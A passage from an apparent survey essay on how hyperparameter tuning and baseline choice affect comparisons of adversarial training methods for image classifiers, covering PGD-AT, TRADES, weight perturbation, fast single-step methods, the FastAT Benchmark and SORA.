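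Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing ways to use a pretrained language model. Leaving the model's word representations fixed worked better with roughly 6 to 24 hours of computation, but continuing to train them worked better with ten days. Readers can rarely check for this effect because authors often leave out the details. None of the 50 conference papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues picked at random reported everything they recommend.

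The range of settings also matters, because a larger search doesn't help if it covers the wrong range. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that one part of the space of settings can make method J look better than method K, while another part gives the opposite result. The dispute over weight decay was a small example, since whether PGD-AT beat TRADES depended on which of two common values each method used.

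Cooper and colleagues propose a version of random search that provably avoids such misleading conclusions within a given compute budget. Cooper's 2024 dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, adds that researchers tend to choose search ranges from folklore, if they search at all.

### Four routes to an undertuned baseline

A baseline can be undertuned without anyone intending it. Authors spend months getting a new method to work, and each adjustment is a tuning attempt that the baseline doesn't get. Two papers show how ordinary choices add to this difference in tuning.

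*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) proposes a method intended to make a network robust while keeping its clean accuracy high. Its largest comparison on CIFAR-10 lists 14 rival methods, and ten of the results are copied from other papers. Those ten results therefore depend on how well the methods were tuned in the earlier work.

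They ran the other four methods themselves, using default settings for TRADES and two others and taking the PGD-AT settings from an official code repository. Default settings reflect what a method's developers knew when they released the code, so they are not neutral. The PGD-AT baseline reached 46.26% under AutoAttack with a WRN-34-10, while Pang and colleagues had reached 52.19% with the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy.

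Their own method adds a term to the loss, and they tried five strengths of it on each of two networks. On CIFAR-10, the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD-20 ranged from 48.71% to 52.24% across these strengths. The best strength was 100 for that network and 30 for the ResNet-18. They also compared several choices of layers for the term to act on. Each adjustable term in a new loss gives researchers a reason to run this kind of search, and PGD-AT has no matching term.

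| WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, run by Waseda and colleagues | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| PGD-AT, run by Pang and colleagues | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| New method | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| New method with weight averaging | 90.06% | 54.03% |

The new method's robust accuracy is 4.5 points higher than its own baseline's but 1.4 points lower than the better-tuned PGD-AT network's. Its clean accuracy, which was the main aim, is 4.8 points higher than either baseline's. With weight averaging, its robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher than the better-tuned baseline's, but Gowal and colleagues found that weight averaging adds 1.4 points to PGD-AT too.

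A baseline can also be undertuned when every method uses the same recipe, if that recipe was developed for the new method. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) replace most of the training attack with a penalty based on a second-order approximation of the loss. The penalty brought no meaningful gain in networks with batch normalisation, so they removed batch normalisation from their small network, a ResNet-10. They did this for all methods, but the change was made to suit SOAR. On the SVHN dataset, PGD-AT learned nothing useful with this network, and they took its score from another paper that used a Wide ResNet.

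### What equal tuning can mean

Authors who want to treat two methods equally must decide what to keep equal. The simplest choice is to give both the same settings, as the FastAT Benchmark later did with a shared recipe for every method. This rules out a hidden difference in weight decay. But the best settings for one loss may be poor for another, so the result can depend on which method the settings were tuned for.

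Another option is to give each method the same number of trials over comparable ranges. This removes the best-of-$n$ effect, but if a method has more settings, each one is searched less thoroughly. Trials of one method may also take longer than trials of another. On a Wide ResNet, Ma and colleagues measured 19 minutes per epoch for PGD-AT and 39.6 minutes for TRADES.

With equal compute, PGD-AT would therefore get about 20 trials for every 10 of TRADES. If the two methods were equally good, the extra trials would give PGD-AT an expected lead of 0.33 standard deviations. Someone with a fixed compute budget may consider that fair, because a method that needs less compute per trial is easier to tune. The comparison is less fair as a test of which loss is better.

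Answering that question requires comparing the best results each method can achieve. Nobody can establish these exactly, but researchers can keep tuning both methods until further trials stop helping. Even then, they have to decide how to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and this decision can strongly affect the comparison, as the TRADES weight $\beta$ shows.

Ma and colleagues trained TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and reported the best. The table shows results for five of those values and for PGD-AT on the same network.

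| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 83.69% | 35.27% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 80.20% | 42.53% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 5$ | 78.39% | 44.40% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 9$ | 75.61% | 45.38% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 15$ | 72.80% | 44.80% |
| PGD-AT | 80.64% | 42.86% |

With $\beta = 1$, PGD-AT leads TRADES by 7.6 points of robust accuracy. With $\beta = 9$, TRADES leads by 2.5 points, but by only 1.3 under the strongest attack used. The two methods are closest in clean accuracy at $\beta = 3$, where PGD-AT is slightly ahead in both clean and robust accuracy. In this experiment, then, TRADES gets its lead by giving up 5 points of clean accuracy.

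The formula of Dodge and colleagues shows what the search itself was worth. Someone who picked one of the ten values at random would expect 39.8% under PGD-20, 3 points below PGD-AT. Keeping the better of two random picks would raise the expected score to 43.7%, and the best of five would reach 45.1%. (Few people would choose at random, since 6 is a well-known default, but a new loss has no such default until its authors search for one.)

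One large study, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), avoided this search by fixing $\beta$ at 1, on the grounds that the PGD-AT loss has nothing comparable to tune and that a free $\beta$ would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This makes the number of adjustable settings equal, but setting $\beta$ to 1 can put TRADES at a disadvantage. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, TRADES had ten points lower robust accuracy with $\beta = 1$ than with the best value.

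PGD-AT has a similar setting. Raising the perturbation limit used in training trades clean accuracy for robustness, as Gowal and colleagues found. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, had already tuned PGD-AT by varying both this limit and the share of perturbed images in each batch. On SVHN, their most robust configuration had 40.0% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. Among configurations that lost at most 14 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, the most robust had 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy. A fair comparison could vary these settings for PGD-AT and $\beta$ for TRADES, then compare the methods at equal clean accuracy.

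### Comparing the losses with equal compute

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* is still one of the more careful comparisons of the two losses, because it tunes every configuration separately. It covers fine-tuning, which starts from a network already trained on a large dataset. It tests 40 pretrained networks with both losses and three fine-tuning procedures on six small image datasets, 1,440 configurations in total. Both losses use the same 10-step training attack with a limit of 4/255.

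Each configuration had 140 minutes of computation for tuning. Equal compute seemed fairer than equal trials because the largest networks have nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it gave large networks fewer trials. For full fine-tuning, the search covered the learning rate and weight decay, with separate values for the pretrained part and the new final layer, and whether to lower the learning rate gradually. The search kept the settings with the lowest value of each method's own loss on validation images, not those with the highest robust accuracy.

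The tests measured accuracy on clean images, under three types of AutoAttack perturbation, and on images with ordinary damage such as blur or noise. TRADES did better than PGD-AT overall, most clearly in large networks. It was better in convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention, but the two losses did about equally well in purely attention-based networks. Eight of the nine best configurations under the longest procedure (three in each size class) used TRADES.

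This does not contradict the poor result that Ma and colleagues got for $\beta = 1$, because the studies measure different things. The overall ranking includes performance on clean images and ordinary damage as well as attacks, and a low $\beta$ protects clean accuracy. The limit is also half as large, and the networks are pretrained. The study is good evidence that TRADES works well for fine-tuning, even without tuning $\beta$, but it provides little evidence about the one-to-two-point gap on CIFAR-10, where the networks start from random weights and the ranking uses robust accuracy alone.

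### The cost of a proper search

Tuning adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every trial has to run the attack. Duesterwald and colleagues showed early on that tuning was still worthwhile. They tested 50 combinations of two settings on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN, and trained every combination ten times. The best settings differed between the datasets, and robustness on SVHN had several peaks, so they concluded that no single combination would work everywhere. In their search experiments, results improved little after about 50 trials.

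In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) ran a much larger search, training 19,208 configurations on three combinations of network and dataset in about 50,000 GPU hours. The grid was still coarse. It covered nine settings, most of them at only two values, and no run lasted more than 16 epochs. It also left out weight decay, the setting that mattered most in the experiments of Pang and colleagues.

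Tuning required more computation partly because the models were trained first on clean images and then on perturbed ones. Letting the learning rate, momentum and batch size differ between the two phases increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. On average, using separate settings lowered the best configuration's adversarial error by a relative 5% or so, for example from 50% to 47.5%.

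A fair baseline requires far less tuning than an exhaustive grid. At the speeds that Ma and colleagues measured, a 110-epoch run on a Wide ResNet takes about 35 hours with PGD-AT and 73 hours with TRADES. Twenty trials of each would take roughly 2,100 GPU hours, though newer hardware is faster. Waseda and colleagues trained their WRN-34-10 in about ten hours. A large laboratory has enough hardware for twenty trials of each method, but the compute required helps explain why a small group might use default settings for the baseline. Five trials of each would take a quarter of the GPU time and, if scores are normally distributed, give more than 60% of the expected benefit of twenty.

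Mendes and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for tuning by screening configurations with a training attack that used fewer steps. Errors after training with 5 or 10 attack steps always had a correlation above 0.8 with errors after training with 20 steps. For single-step training, the correlation fell as low as 0.53 and was weakest at large perturbation limits. Letting an existing search method vary the number of attack steps made it up to 2.1 times faster. They measured final error under PGD, however, so these correlations don't show that the same shortcut would find the best configuration under AutoAttack.

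### Tuning against a weak attack

More tuning makes a comparison worse if a misleading score guides it. Ma and colleagues found an extreme case while developing SOAR. When they computed SOAR's penalty at the clean image, the network had 89.24% accuracy under PGD-20 but 2.86% against perturbations made for a different network. The high score came from gradient masking, and a search guided only by PGD-20 would have chosen this version.

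They noticed the problem and computed the penalty at a slightly perturbed image instead. The new version scored 56.06% under PGD-20, compared with 45.38% for their tuned TRADES baseline. But under one of AutoAttack's attacks, a version of PGD that aims for particular wrong classes, its accuracy fell to 18.25%, while TRADES scored 40.27%. They had carefully tuned TRADES, MART and one other baseline, but the comparison was still misleading because it relied on a weak attack.

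The same thing can happen to TRADES by chance. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds:

| Run | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 10.42% |

Choosing between these two runs by PGD-10 accuracy would select the one with half the robust accuracy of the other. The study counts a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy is at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With $\beta = 3$, ten of ten runs were unstable with batches of 128, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one of six runs unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none at $\beta = 3$ or 6.

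These runs kept the learning rate constant, but the usual cuts did not remove the problem:

| $\beta$, with learning-rate cuts (CIFAR-100) | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 29.40% | 24.40% |

A search limited to $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ would choose $\beta = 1$ by a third of a point and lose 18 points under AutoAttack. Including $\beta = 6$ would avoid this mistake, but by a margin of only 0.6 points.

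Extra trials increase this risk. With $\beta = 6$, batches of 128 and a constant learning rate, one of ten runs was unstable. If the true rate is 10%, a search of 20 such runs has an 88% chance of including at least one unstable network, and an unstable network may well rank first under PGD-10. A larger test set would not help, because the error comes from the attack. Researchers can still use PGD for the many intermediate runs if they test the leading candidates with Square Attack or the full AutoAttack before choosing one.

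## 2020 to 2026: new methods tested against stronger baselines

Once good settings for PGD-AT were public, researchers could use them for the baseline and measure how much a new method still added. The gain is usually a point or two at most. Adversarial weight perturbation gained 1.4 points over early-stopped PGD-AT with the larger weight decay, and adversarial distributional training gained 0.8 over the same baseline. In a 2026 comparison of fast methods, none was clearly more robust than PGD-AT with weight averaging, but several came close in less than half the training time.

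### Adversarial weight perturbation

PGD-AT perturbs only the training images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the network's weights, which favours weights that still work after a small change. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the training problem is

$$\min_w \; \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w+v,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big], \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

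Here $v$ is the change to the weights $w$, and $\gamma$ limits that change to a small fraction of each layer's size.

For each batch, AWP uses PGD to create perturbed images, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on them. It computes the gradient at these shifted weights and applies the update to the original weights. This adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that PGD-AT uses with a 10-step attack, or about 9% more computation.

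The PGD-AT baseline was strong, with 52.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, and AWP raised this to 54.04%. Both used WRN-34-10 with the same schedule and weight decay, and both results come from the best checkpoint.

AWP also raised TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17%, but this 3.1-point gain probably overestimates AWP's benefit, because the baseline appears to be the network released in 2019. Pang and colleagues retuned TRADES and reached 53.8% with the same architecture, which would reduce the gain to about 2.4 points. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different code.

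*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* attributes the benefit of AWP mainly to reduced robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it considerably, perhaps because the network used capacity to resist changes to its weights. AWP's effect therefore partly overlaps with that of early stopping, so comparing final checkpoints would make its advantage look larger. The 1.4-point gain over PGD-AT is more informative because the baseline also used early stopping.

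### Adversarial distributional training

PGD-AT trains on one perturbation per image at a time. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, instead learn a probability distribution $p$ over perturbations and train on samples from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda H(p) \Big]$$

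The entropy $H(p)$ is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to PGD-AT.

In the main version, each perturbation value is $\epsilon \tanh(u)$, where $u$ comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The tanh function keeps the value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For every image, the method optimizes these means and standard deviations over seven steps, using five random samples per step, so training takes about five times as long as PGD-AT with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a second network to generate the perturbations.

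The learned perturbations are more varied than those from restarting PGD. Their average distance from each other is 1.95, compared with 1.56 for restarted PGD. But they aren't much stronger. A PGD-AT network had 49.97% accuracy under an attack based on the learned distributions and 50.03% under PGD-20.

Dong and colleagues compare their method with three PGD-AT baselines: their own WRN-28-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues released, and a WRN-34-10 trained with the settings of Rice and colleagues. They trained a new version of their method to match the third baseline.

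| PGD-AT baseline | Baseline, PGD-100 | Main new method, PGD-100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 2017 network | 45.33% | 51.69% | 6.4 |
| Dong and colleagues' first baseline | 49.40% | 51.69% | 2.3 |
| Settings of Rice and colleagues | 54.20% | 55.01% | 0.8 |

Better settings and a deeper network improved PGD-AT by 4.8 points, about twice the new method's gain over the first retrained baseline. With these changes, PGD-AT also beats the new method trained with the old settings by 2.5 points.

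The remaining 0.8 points are probably not just luck, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points if both methods vary between runs as much as Gowal and colleagues' baseline did. The versions that need less compute gained only 0.4 and 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. But their clean accuracy was about a point higher than PGD-AT's, and the advantage was similar under the old settings.

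Extra computation may explain part of the main version's gain. Gowal and colleagues added half a point to PGD-AT by increasing the training attack from 10 to 16 steps, and Dong and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal compute. The rerun also measured robustness only with PGD. In their earlier tests, which used several attacks, the gain over the first retrained baseline was also 2.3 points, so gradient masking is not an obvious explanation.

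Dong and colleagues also combined their method with the TRADES loss. With $\beta = 6$, this raised robust accuracy under their full set of attacks from 52.64% to 54.21%, and clean accuracy by 0.6 points. They reproduced the TRADES baseline from its official code, which used the smaller weight decay. Pang and colleagues later retuned TRADES with the same architecture and perturbation limit, and it averaged 54.28% under AutoAttack. Ordinary tuning therefore made TRADES about as robust as the distributional method did.

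The new method beat the older PGD-AT baseline by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN. Those gains might also shrink against a better-tuned baseline, since the CIFAR-10 gain did.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues tuned their baseline more directly, by searching a grid for the best fixed weight decay. Their own method recomputes the weight decay $\lambda_t$ at each update:

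$$\lambda_t = r\,\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

The weight decay term has size $\lambda_t \|w_t\|$, so this rule keeps it at a fixed fraction $r$ of the size of the loss gradient. If the gradient halves while the weights stay the same size, the weight decay term halves too. The ratio between the two no longer drifts during training, though someone still has to choose $r$.

Adaptive weight decay gains 4.8 points over the best fixed value, the largest gain of the three methods, but it still scores about two points below the PGD-AT network of Pang and colleagues. The result is good evidence that adapting weight decay helps in Ghiasi and colleagues' setup, and weaker evidence that it would improve Pang and colleagues' stronger network.

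### The FastAT Benchmark

Fast adversarial training is meant to use less computation than PGD-AT, usually by using a single attack step. Its main problem is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch. Accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high or even rises, so measuring it doesn't reveal the collapse.

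In *FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026), Pan and Yao compared 19 fast methods with two versions of PGD-AT. They reimplemented every method in one codebase, banned extra training data and ran each configuration with three random seeds. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the closely related PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet.

The shared recipe uses 100 epochs, batches of 128, a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, a learning rate that rises and then falls gradually, and label smoothing of 0.4. It also averages weights with $\tau = 0.9995$, which covers roughly the last five epochs on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

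The next table includes five of the fast methods:

- NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images
- LIET removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting
- FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training
- FGSM-RS-CS changes how training perturbs the images to make convergence smoother
- N-FGSM adds random noise larger than the perturbation limit before its single step

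Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with training time in minutes in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49% (117) | 26.90% (117) | 19.77% (476) |
| PGD-AT | 44.33% (116) | 21.44% (112) | 17.04% (476) |
| NuAT | 50.10% (49) | 14.41% (52) | 10.20% (255) |
| LIET | 49.99% (43) | 26.64% (39) | 19.88% (191) |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% (44) | 26.29% (44) | 19.55% (187) |
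| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% (30) | 26.20% (31) | 18.74% (167) |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% (32) | 24.86% (34) | 18.79% (136) |

PGD-AT with weight averaging has the highest score on both CIFAR datasets. LIET leads by 0.11 points on Tiny ImageNet, but that is about one standard error of the difference, so the two are effectively tied. LIET has lower clean accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

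The fast methods generally do shorten training. LIET takes between a third and two-fifths as long as PGD-AT with weight averaging and stays within half a point of its robust accuracy. FGSM-RS-CS is almost four times as fast on CIFAR-10 and loses less than two points. Some methods save time but need far more memory. FGSM-PGI uses 18.6 GB on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD-AT with weight averaging. The gradient-alignment method GradAlign is slower than PGD-AT on Tiny ImageNet, taking about ten hours compared with eight.

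The choice of attack again affects the ranking. Under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, six fast methods beat PGD-AT with weight averaging, LIET by 1.6 points, but none of them beats it under AutoAttack.

Some of the methods are also unreliable. ELLE, which encourages the loss to change almost linearly around each image, averages 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With only three runs, a spread that wide suggests that one collapsed.

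### Which PGD-AT is the baseline?

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or exceed PGD-AT with a fraction of the computation. The strength of this claim depends on which version of PGD-AT they mean. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat the plain version on CIFAR-10, one of them by only 0.01 points, but none beats the version with weight averaging.

It is not entirely clear how the two versions of PGD-AT differ. According to the paper, all methods used weight averaging, yet it lists PGD-AT with and without it. The plain version uses 0.08 to 0.09 GB less memory than the averaged one on all three datasets. Because this difference barely changes when the images get larger, it is more likely to come from an extra copy of the weights than from the images. Several simple fast methods use as much memory as the averaged version, so plain PGD-AT is probably the only entry without weight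 averaging. The project page for the *FastAT Benchmark* describes a shared configuration file plus one for each method, which would allow such an exception.

If so, the plain version is the wrong baseline for the fast methods, because they have an advantage it lacks. It is also weak by the standards of earlier work, scoring 4.2 points below the 48.51% that Pang and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 without weight averaging.

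The learning-rate schedule may explain much of this shortfall. Gowal and colleagues found that the cosine schedule, which is also gradual, lowered their PGD-AT baseline's score by 3.3 points. Weight averaging might then recover some of the loss, which would help explain why the two versions are 6.2 points apart when Gowal and colleagues gained only 1.4 points from averaging. The plain version may also lack label smoothing, although Pang and colleagues found that smoothing had a much smaller effect than this.

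The averaged version reaches 50.49% in the benchmark, close to the 49.9% expected from adding the 1.4 points from weight averaging to Pang and colleagues' earlier result of 48.51%. This version is therefore the better of the two for judging whether a fast method matches well-trained PGD-AT.

### Shared settings and the benchmark's ranking

Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method a comparative advantage because every method uses them. That would be true only if both techniques helped every method equally, and weight averaging may help most when a method overfits or its robust accuracy fluctuates between epochs. Pang and colleagues also found that label smoothing of 0.4 was no better than none for PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 under a strong attack, so 0.4 isn't the obvious choice for the baseline.

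Many fast methods also have their own settings, such as the strength of a penalty. Pan and Yao describe the shared recipe in detail but don't describe any search over these settings. Untuned settings may have hurt NuAT, which is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on the other two datasets, possibly because its penalty suits ten classes but not 100 or 200.

Four of the 19 fast methods come from earlier papers by Pan, Yao and other colleagues. These are LIET and three methods that start from a universal perturbation, meaning one that fools the network on many images. They take four of the top six places among fast methods on each CIFAR dataset, and four of the top five on Tiny ImageNet. They may rank high because they are good methods, or partly because researchers usually know best how to set up their own methods, an advantage that a shared recipe does not remove. Other researchers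 could test for this advantage by using the released code to tune each method's own settings within the same budget.

### SORA and datasets without established settings

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested fast methods on datasets where nobody had tuned them before. Their own method, SORA, adapts the size of the single attack step to try to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

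They found that a collapsed network can resist perturbations of the size used in training and still fail against smaller ones in the same direction. In such cases the loss curves sharply around the image, so a large step can overshoot the worst point. SORA estimates the curvature from two gradients that training computes anyway: $g$, taken before the attack step, and $g'$, taken after it. With $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$, it keeps a running average $v$ of

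$$\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

This ratio is 1 if the gradient does not change. For the next batch, the largest allowed step is

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. (If $v$ reaches 1, SORA uses $2\epsilon$.) With the usual limit, $2\epsilon$ is 16/255. If $v$ falls to 0.5, the largest step shrinks to 0.04, or about 10/255. SORA then chooses a random step between zero and this maximum for each pixel value.

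On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always uses the maximum, so the adaptive part has little effect. It matters much more on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images for detecting colorectal cancer. Removing it there lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice of steps barely changed the accuracy.

For established datasets, Teymourian and colleagues used the settings that each baseline's authors recommended, and they adjusted those settings for new datasets. They report spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning their own method, but do not give the number of configurations tried for each. They also tuned SORA on PathMNIST in a grid of 27 configurations and used the one with the second-highest PGD-10 accuracy. That configuration averaged 43.56% over three seeds, two points below its score in the grid.

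The next table gives results on PathMNIST with a PreActResNet-18. AAER, another fast method, penalizes cases where the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 10 steps | 77.62% | 50.70% |
| TRADES | 75.25% | 48.28% |
| PGD-AT, 2 steps | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% |
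| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% |

SORA is the most robust single-step method in this experiment, though its lead over ELLE is smaller than the variation between runs. Its robust accuracy is 15 points below that of 10-step PGD-AT, a far larger gap than any in the top half of the FastAT results on CIFAR-10. Some of that gap comes from a trade-off with clean accuracy, which is 7 points higher for SORA. But 2-step PGD-AT has 5.3 points more robust accuracy than SORA and only 1.4 points less clean accuracy, and it needs just one more forward and backward pass per batch (three instead of two).

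N-FGSM and AAER almost completely fail here, even though they are among the better fast methods on CIFAR-10. To see whether tuning would help, Teymourian and colleagues tried other settings for several older methods:

| Method | PGD-10, original setting | PGD-10, best setting tried |
|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 40.52% | 44.21% |
| N-FGSM | 18.84% | 37.08% |
| ZeroGrad | 5.69% | 16.42% |
| GradAlign | 0.78% | 8.65% |

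(ZeroGrad ignores pixel values with very small gradients when it perturbs an image.)

Tuning doubled N-FGSM's score and brought ELLE level with SORA, so the main comparison may have understated ELLE's performance. That comparison used a penalty strength of 1,000 for ELLE, although Teymourian and colleagues note that the ELLE paper recommends 4,000 to 20,000 to avoid catastrophic overfitting. ELLE's four best results on PathMNIST all used values in that range. However, PGD-10 may overstate the robustness of some of these tuned models. With its original setting, N-FGSM scored 18.84% under PGD-10 but 1.90% under AutoAttack.

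Teymourian and colleagues object to tuning methods separately for each dataset, because a method that needs several training runs to find its settings is no longer fast. A setting that works well on one dataset can also do poorly on another. N-FGSM's PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 48.73% to 39.84% when it uses the setting that works best on PathMNIST. This is a good reason to prefer SORA when there is time for only one run, but it does not show that SORA would be more robust than the other methods if every method were properly tuned.

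Even with fixed settings, SORA does not always beat other methods. On TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, N-FGSM is 0.4 to 1.8 points more robust than SORA on all four networks tested. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, SORA scores 43.83%, N-FGSM 43.95%, and 10-step PGD-AT 46.15%.

PGD-AT worked well on the new datasets. On PathMNIST, the 10-step version scored between 47% and 51% under AutoAttack with all four networks. TRADES, with its usual CIFAR-10 setting of $\beta = 6$, scored exactly 18.64% on both clean and perturbed images with two of the networks. A network gets that score by always predicting the most common class, so these runs had learned nothing useful. A different $\beta$ might have fixed them, but PGD-AT has no such weight to tune.

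### Comparing the two studies

Teymourian and colleagues' results also help interpret the two PGD-AT versions in the FastAT Benchmark. Both studies tested several of the same methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but they used different training recipes. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, 10-step PGD-AT scored 46.46% under AutoAttack. The table shows each fast method's lead over PGD-AT in percentage points.

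| Method | Teymourian and colleagues | Pan and Yao, averaged PGD-AT | Pan and Yao, plain PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | −2.5 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| GradAlign | −4.0 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| ZeroGrad | −3.9 | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| Free adversarial training | −4.4 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The studies agree that PGD-AT is more robust than all four methods if the averaged version is the baseline. With the plain version, three of the four comparisons reverse and the fourth is a tie. The recipe also greatly changes absolute scores. N-FGSM scores 3.8 points higher in one study than in the other, a larger difference than its gap to PGD-AT in either.

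NuAT shows how much a method's own settings can matter. Teymourian and colleagues found that its usual penalty weight of 4 made training collapse on datasets with many classes, so they lowered it to 1. NuAT then scored 22.19% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the highest of the single-step methods they tested and less than a point below PGD-AT. In Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, it came last on the same dataset and network, at 14.41%. The results reversed on CIFAR-10, where NuAT was the best fast method in the benchmark but averaged only 18.60% for Teymourian and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Neither study's ranking alone is a good guide to how well NuAT can perform.

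### Larger images and other architectures

Controlled comparisons get expensive as images grow. ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 117,000 training images, uses pictures with 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on it with four single-step methods:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SORA | 57.26% | 18.56% |
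| AAER | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| N-FGSM | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| FGSM | 15.98% | 0.00% |

SORA used the same settings as on the other datasets, while the baselines used published ImageNet-100 settings where these existed. Its 1.4-point lead over AAER in robust accuracy is uncertain because it comes from a single run, but its 9-point lead in clean accuracy is much less likely to be due to chance. The comparison does not include PGD-AT, so it can't show how much robustness is lost by training faster.

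The 2018 feature-denoising experiment included a carefully trained PGD-AT baseline on full ImageNet, but its 3.4-point gain came from changing the network, not from a new loss or a faster attack.

Differences between training methods can also depend on the architecture. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, on CIFAR-10. Nine of the ten single-step methods scored within 0.7 points of one another under AutoAttack, including plain FGSM, which collapses completely on their convolutional networks. The differences were larger on PathMNIST, where SORA scored 25.74% and 2-step PGD-AT scored 43.09%.

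## How much of the rise in robust accuracy came from new training methods

The best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 rose almost 30 points, from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 73.71% in 2024. Better settings for PGD-AT account for about eight of those points. Switching from PGD-AT to TRADES accounts for one or two when both losses are well tuned. Most of the rest came from training large networks for much longer on millions of generated images.

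### The record from 2017 to 2025

Four papers account for nearly all of the rise since 2021. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, enlarged the training set with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how to divide compute between a larger network and more images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the convolutional network with a transformer.

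The next table tracks the record robust accuracy for networks trained without extra photographs. All scores except the last are on the RobustBench leaderboard. The final column gives the number of images each network processed during training, including repeats, calculated from the length of the run.

| Year | Source | AutoAttack | Network | Generated images | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
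| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | WRN-34-10 | none | 10 million |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.08% | WRN-34-10 | none | 4 million |
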